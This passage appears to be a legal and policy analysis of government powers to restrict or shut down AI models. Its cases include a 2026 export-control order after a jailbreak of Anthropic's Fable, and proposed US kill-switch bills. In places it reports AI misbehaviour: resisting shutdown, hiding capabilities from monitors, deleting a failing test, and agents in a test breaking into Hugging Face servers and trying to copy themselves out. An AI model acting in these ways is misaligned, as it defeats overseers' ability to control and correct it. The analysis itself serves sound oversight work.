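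The fullest test of a forced sale concerns the video app TikTok. Its American operating company is based in California, but its parent, ByteDance, has operations in China, where it developed the algorithm that recommends videos. U.S. officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched.

In August 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), Trump used emergency economic powers to ban dealings with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the ban because it exceeded those powers. He also ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged that order, and in February 2021 a court paused the case so that the Biden administration could seek a settlement. In a plan called Project Texas, ByteDance offered to store American data in the US and let officials examine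 its code. Officials concluded that its proposals left too much risk, and the two sides never finalized an agreement.

In 2024 Congress instead made it illegal for companies in the US to distribute, maintain or update TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless the president found that a sale had ended Chinese control. The law put pressure on ByteDance through companies that American courts could easily reach, such as Apple and Google, whose app stores carried TikTok. These companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 per affected user, and TikTok had more than 170 million American users.

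The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that keeping Americans' data from China justified the law regardless of what people said on TikTok. It emphasized that its ruling was narrow. The decision offers some support for forcing a Chinese company to sell an AI business, but much less for forcing an American owner to do so, because the court relied on a foreign adversary's access to the data.

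Trump, by then back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle and Silver Lake, both American, and MGX of Abu Dhabi together own 45% of the new joint venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The venture took over data protection and content moderation for American users, and Americans hold a majority on its seven-member board. The recommendation algorithm is to be retrained using only American data, according to Fortune (2026). ByteDance thus lost majority ownership and much of its direct control over the American service.

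ByteDance kept the largest single stake, 19.9%, and still wholly owns the companies that handle TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. It also owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 law, under which a valid sale must rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The government can argue that American retraining and supervision remove the danger, but Congress had asked for separation. Fortune observes that, apart from the change in ownership, the arrangement largely follows Project Texas.

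A forced sale would probably take even less away from a foreign AI company. American users' data and accounts were valuable to ByteDance mainly as part of a service in America, but a parent company that sold a dangerous model could keep a copy of the weights and run it at home. Congress would also need to pass a new law, because the 2024 law covers apps that have more than a million monthly users and let people create, share and view content. An agent that breaks into networks doesn't need those features or that many users.

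### When the government is also a customer

The US government buys AI from firms it might have to give orders to. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Fortune, 2025). GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform, had more than 1.7 million users by September 2026, out of a workforce of over 3 million, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). Each civilian agency can buy Grok for 42 cents under an agreement announced by the GSA, the government's purchasing agency. The low price makes it easy to start using Grok, but an agency can't tell from it how much stopping would cost.

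The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has also tried to restrict one of these suppliers. In April 2026, it sued xAI for running the Southaven turbines without permits under the Clean Air Act. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits and to impose penalties of $124,426 a day. An order to stop the turbines would be a more serious threat than the penalties, which would total about $45 million for a year of violations, compared with xAI's $20 billion investment in the Southaven operation.

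The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, asked the court to let the government join the case and end it. In an attached declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Grok as one of only four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks. He said it had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He also said many of the Pentagon's tools would be "severely impacted" if limits on energy or computing prevented it from deploying and upgrading Grok.

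Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs the turbines. A copy of Grok on the Pentagon's own servers could keep running if Colossus 2 lost power, though xAI might take longer to improve it. Stanley also counts two other models that could do critical classified work.

The government's motives are also hard to separate. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, rejects the security argument and accuses the government of protecting wealthy technology companies. AP's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) reports that Musk was the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign. The administration also wants to speed up AI and energy projects generally. Any of these motives could explain the motion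 without military dependence. Still, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the US had never before joined a citizen's lawsuit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

The judge, Debra Brown, ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it. She found the government's security concerns irrelevant to that question (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). She wrote that Congress had meant to let individuals sue even when governments choose not to enforce the Clean Air Act (quoted in Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss the case. As of early November, she had not decided whether to stop the turbines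 while the case continued.

A private group may be able to restrict a cluster that the government wants to protect, but only on grounds unrelated to what the cluster computes. xAI said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year. After that, the lawsuit would no longer threaten Grok's electricity, no matter how dangerous Grok had become.

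Because there are so few suppliers, the state could reach most of the leading American models with a few orders. The small number may also make it reluctant to issue them, since each order could take away a large part of the AI its own soldiers and officials use. The Southaven motion is consistent with that reluctance, subject to the reservations about motive.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic evidently didn't prevent a confrontation between them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems, yet the Pentagon was threatening the company over its safeguards, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). But the Pentagon was also arranging a replacement, and by September SecureWorld (2026) listed Google, OpenAI and Grok as suppliers to GenAI.mil, but not Claude. This suggests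 that dependence may delay action until a substitute is available. It is only one case, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude's use, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the government would give up a model it considered dangerous.

In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Buying from several developers would let the government suspend one of them with less disruption to its own work. Having several suppliers wouldn't help much if all their models had the same dangerous skill, since the government would then have to suspend the substitutes too. A government that owned shares in its suppliers would have another reason to hesitate before suspending them.

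## How export controls took two models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched them off for all customers worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time a government had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. The whole intervention consisted of one letter to Anthropic imposing the restriction and two more lifting it.

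### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and had approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

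The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and accounts of that day differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that it refused. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow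 jailbreak, and that it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

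Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and the talks went on for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable, which stayed offline. This order makes sense because officials could individually vet the approved users, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

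A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. In the letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change".

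### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Under the export regulations, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Boston would need a licence to use Fable, but her French flatmate with a green card would not. Anthropic couldn't exclude the student by blocking internet connections from abroad, because she would be connecting from inside the US, and it couldn't tell her immigration status from her email address or payment card.

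Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Business customers make this harder, since the developer may know which company is paying but not who is typing the prompts. Even the approved organizations apparently had this difficulty, because Lutnick had to exempt their foreign employees explicitly in the second letter. The order was already in force and a mistake could bring criminal penalties, so a total shutdown was the only safe way to comply that evening.

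Lutnick's restriction therefore led to a suspension. The order's wording also fit the danger poorly. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans inside the US without fixing the jailbreak, even though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign spy can. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff too, and Rozenshtein points out that controls on such staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

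Developers that fear a similar order now have a reason to start checking their users' nationality. If they do, the next order may cut off much less access than the first one did.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated item or activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes rules about which goods, software and technology need a licence. The requirement in an is-informed letter applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

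Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

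The second ground concerns specific countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Japanese as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A Russian intelligence officer could also get around the order by using an American accomplice, whom it didn't cover. This weakens one possible defense of the order's breadth, that such an officer wouldn't open an account from Moscow in his own name.

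Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House raised a procedural question about the first ground in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

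### Is remote access an export?

Both grounds depend on an export, or something the law treats as one. The obvious kind is sending an item out of the country. The regulations also count it as a "deemed export" when someone in the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even if nothing crosses a border. A person who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server.

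BIS's past statements make it hard to call that an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and companies widely rely on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that when BIS revised its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

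The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will respond with an argument about distillation. Someone who distils a model asks it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If a model trained on enough answers can do much of what the original does, selling access to the original looks like a slow way of handing over the technology.

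The essay replies with an analogy to an older rule about ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code its programmers wrote. This is laborious, and the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though it is possible. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. That seems right as a reading of the rules, but it is less reassuring about the risk, since Anthropic's own complaints imply that distillation happens in practice.

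Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks, so a working exploit sent to a user abroad might count as an export of controlled technology. But a ban on all access would then guard against only a small share of answers, and it would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them. The letter also applied the licence requirement to the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

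In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when the dispute ended. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle doubts about whether an agency already has it.

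The part of the order that took the models away from the public had the weakest legal support. Commerce's best legal case is for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them the weights probably does release the technology. An order limited to those employees would have left every customer online.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

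Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company, an Anthropic customer, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that access to a hosted model is not an export under the statute.

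Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore never decided whether BIS may treat remote access as an export. An affected company could sue after another such letter, but a suspension that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court reaches the merits.

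### The objections and the government's case

Critics objected first to the secrecy. The public could read the order only because journalists obtained it, and Anthropic's customers had no warning. The government may have had a good reason to hide the details of a jailbreak that still worked, but that reason doesn't cover the order's legal basis or the conditions for restoring the models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies (S&P Global (2026)).

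The government also appeared to single out Anthropic, as it reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber skills. The two sides were already in conflict because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. When Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

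Those tests weaken the government's case, but they come from the company with the most to gain from them. They also cover only what Amazon's researchers had extracted so far. Officials may have feared that a more determined attacker could use the same opening to reach skills the weaker models lack. OpenAI, like Anthropic, came under pressure. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, which shows that officials could get a similar result without a letter.

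In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI as the body within Commerce that does such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness, but outsiders would need to see CAISI's assessment to know.

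The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. If officials believed this, they couldn't spend months writing a regulation while the public kept using Fable. Just Security, which criticizes the secrecy, concedes that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off private orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

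Urgency justifies the first evening much better than the next 18 days. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, the immediate danger had passed, and officials had time to show the company their evidence in writing and bring in the other departments. An emergency order that expired after a few days unless officials had done both would have been as fast and much easier to defend.

The episode also made the testing scheme in Trump's executive order of 2 June look less voluntary. According to Spencer Fane, the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary path.

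### What the order removed, and why it worked

The order removed access to only two models. Anthropic kept the weights, the accelerators and its other models, which customers could still use. Its American staff could lawfully keep working with Fable and Mythos, and the public got Fable back a day after Lutnick withdrew the requirement. The scope of the order was roughly right for a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards, because it stopped customers from exploiting the jailbreak while engineers fixed the flaw. It would have done nothing about a danger inside the company, such as theft of the weights or an agent that misbehaved during internal testing.

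The order worked because Anthropic, an American company, chose to obey it. Anthropic was last valued at more than $900 billion and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so a long fight with the Commerce Department could have been very expensive. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous deployments, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The company called the order disproportionate but complied the same evening. Its compliance was especially important because the order's legal basis was doubtful, and a company willing to risk prosecution could have kept its models running and made the government defend the order in court.

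The order's effect also depended on Anthropic serving the models centrally. Customers used Fable through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had no copy of the weights. A similar order about an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 would not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

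## Laws that let a government order a shutdown

The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic relied on export law because no federal statute expressly lets an official order a dangerous AI model offline. Several members of Congress want to create that power. The most direct proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the means to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

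### Who would have to obey the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2.50. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours, which at 40% of the chip's rated speed comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the EU's threshold. If cloud prices halved, the bill's compute threshold would double without an amendment.

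The definition covers a company that operates such a system (or a product that incorporates one), offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. This could include a software company that builds agents on someone else's model, but it probably excludes the landlord and the power supplier.

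The revenue condition is ambiguous. If it refers to a single model, a company that releases a new model in March will have earned nothing from it the year before, so the law wouldn't cover the newest systems until at least the following January. If it refers to all of a company's large models together, OpenAI would qualify at once, but a well-funded newcomer with no sales still wouldn't. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would run the scheme, could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

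### What would trigger an order, and what would follow

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
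- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave) or "other structured testing".

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so DHS could often act on a warning sign. But the loss-of-control definition has no minimum severity. A coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test to finish sooner has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out closing a whole service over a deleted test. Officials would still have a lot of discretion in less obvious cases.

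Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would probably not have let DHS act on 12 June in the Fable and Mythos dispute, because a dangerous capability isn't an incident by itself. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak by probing the model, and the government didn't claim that the model had acted on its own or hurt anyone. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to that dispute, in which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law".

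Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require the company to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report the incident to Congress.

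Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company resume if the order turns out to be a mistake. The bill therefore provides for restriction and suspension but not dismantling, so the weights that worried DHS would still exist and a thief could still copy them.

If DHS served an order at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to petition the department to reconsider. The petition wouldn't suspend the order, so the model would remain offline. DHS would have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal, so the company would have its answer by the following Monday. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill doesn't set a deadline for the court or an expiry date for the order, and it doesn't require DHS to state what would end the order.

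A company that broke the general duties, for example by failing to maintain a way to shut down its model, would risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. DHS would have to offer the company a hearing before imposing a penalty, so the penalty wouldn't stop a defiant company immediately. To do that, DHS would need the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction.

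The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

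Those majorities don't guarantee a law. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and in September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The bill, by the Republican senator John Kennedy, would have required developers to install a shutdown capability.

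### Three tests of the text

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which helped inspire it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on another company's servers have left that environment. OpenAI could respond that the whole exercise was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

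Arguing that the model was unreleased seems a weaker defence, because coverage depends on how much a system's computing cost, and OpenAI sells other models that would make it a covered company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports that the agent combined the unreleased model with an existing GPT.

OpenAI could also argue that the models were pursuing their assigned goal. OpenAI says the test prompted them to "pursue advanced exploitation", so breaking into computers was intended and only the target was not. DHS might still show loss of control, because the bill's examples include a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorization. The outcome would be uncertain enough for OpenAI to go to court. Congress could remove most of the doubt by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

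The bill is less effective against a small operator running copied weights. If three people stole a leading closed model and ran it on one server, the model would meet the $100 million condition, but DHS couldn't order them to do anything because their revenue would be far below $500 million. An order to the original developer would leave the copy running. CISA could broaden the definition by rule, and the bill requires it to consider how a model's weights are made available. But CISA must also consider the burden on small businesses, and the bill exempts anyone who operates a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

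Police could still prosecute the theft and seize the server with a warrant. They would have more trouble with a small firm that lawfully downloaded an open-weight model and hadn't yet attacked anyone. That model might not meet the compute condition either. Kimi K2.5, for example, took about a tenth of the computing that $100 million buys in the calculation above.

The bill most clearly covers a released model that resists shutdown, provided its owner meets the revenue condition, because interference with a shutdown instruction is a covered incident even if nobody gets hurt. However, an order would only require the company to do what it has just tried and failed to do. The duty to maintain a working shutdown capability would matter more, but the bill doesn't explicitly require companies to demonstrate that capability before an emergency, CISA's technical standards would be voluntary, and the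 mandatory audit comes only after an order. CISA could require regular drills when it writes the rules.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates doubts that this third case is realistic yet. Giella quotes him as saying that models can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should concentrate on mandatory monitoring. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, responds to such doubts by saying that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Trying in a test is much easier than succeeding against a company's engineers, so this evidence supports preparing a shutdown capability more than it shows that companies have already lost theirs.

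### Acting before an incident

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

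The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. A risk can be present for years without the disaster ever being close. For example, a model that could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack at some unknown date arguably presents the risk today.

The FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use, so the Hugging Face test would not have been exempt. The Secretary would still have had to find that continuing to use the model risked damage on the required scale. The second test case remains a problem because people who only run stolen weights haven't trained a frontier model. An order also binds anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, which doesn't include a thief. The order covers later versions of the developer's own model, including fine-tuned versions and new models trained largely on its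 outputs, so the company couldn't escape it by renaming a modified copy.

The bill covers how an order ends in much more detail. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the risk is too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show its evidence and prove that the evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary couldn't simply issue another on the same facts.

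To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could apply to have it lifted at any point and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days.

These rules would have improved on the June 2026 letter in some ways. The Secretary would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what would end it, and to send Congress a copy within three days. But the restriction on Fable lasted only 18 days, well within the provisional period, during which the bill bars courts from intervening, with one exception. The bill requires the government to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might not have seen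 an official explanation until the day the restriction ended.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations, with criminal liability for willful ones. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

The American AI Security Act would let the government restrict a model before its release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could take another 30. Developers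 would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. Trump's June executive order provides for similar testing, but only if the developer agrees.

Reviewing a model before release spares customers most of the disruption of a withdrawal, because customers such as hospitals have not yet built anything on it. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This stops officials from blocking a model through delay, but a shortage of testers could let a dangerous one through. The review also comes too late to prevent harm during internal testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

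*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their bill, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, which makes this the only one of the four American bills to provide for dismantling.

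The bill's penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving the firm. On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill as not yet formally introduced. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates the bill's introduction in both houses to later that month.

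Crowell & Moring's criteria for superintelligence, which differ from those in the summary, include the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The difference could decide which systems are destroyed under the ban. If unauthorized access were enough by itself, the ban would cover GPT-6 Astra, which is on sale today and can already break into some secured systems. If a system had to meet all the criteria, the ban might cover no existing system. Even the summary's first definition is open to dispute, since current models already outperform most people at many tasks.

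### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". American lawmakers are still debating such a power. A developer that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The top penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach that amount in 60 days.

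The Commission can start with a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's own promises legally binding, much as Lutnick ended the Fable dispute by recording Anthropic's commitments. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern models on the market, so they suit a released model that resists shutdown but would be hard to apply to an unreleased one that escapes from a test. They would also do little about copied weights.

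In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used an older law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy information and age checks. As with Fable, the law had been written for another purpose, and the company complied first and negotiated afterwards.

Britain has no shutdown law specifically for AI. In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make regulations that prohibit specified activities or confiscate property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would probably hesitate to use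 it against one company's model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025 would give ministers a narrower power to issue national security directions to operators of essential services, including large data centers.

Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service without declaring an emergency. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, they can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The rules cover content and data as well as security, so the power is much broader than anything in the American bills. But the rules don't apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in would therefore fall outside them, although the authorities could use China's broader cybersecurity law.

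### False assurance and misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes two main objections to the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the act probably wouldn't help the government stop a cyber intrusion quickly, and that companies would aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also considers a government switch for any communications technology a threat to free speech and extremely dangerous if officials abuse it. Reason compares the act with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of similar fears.

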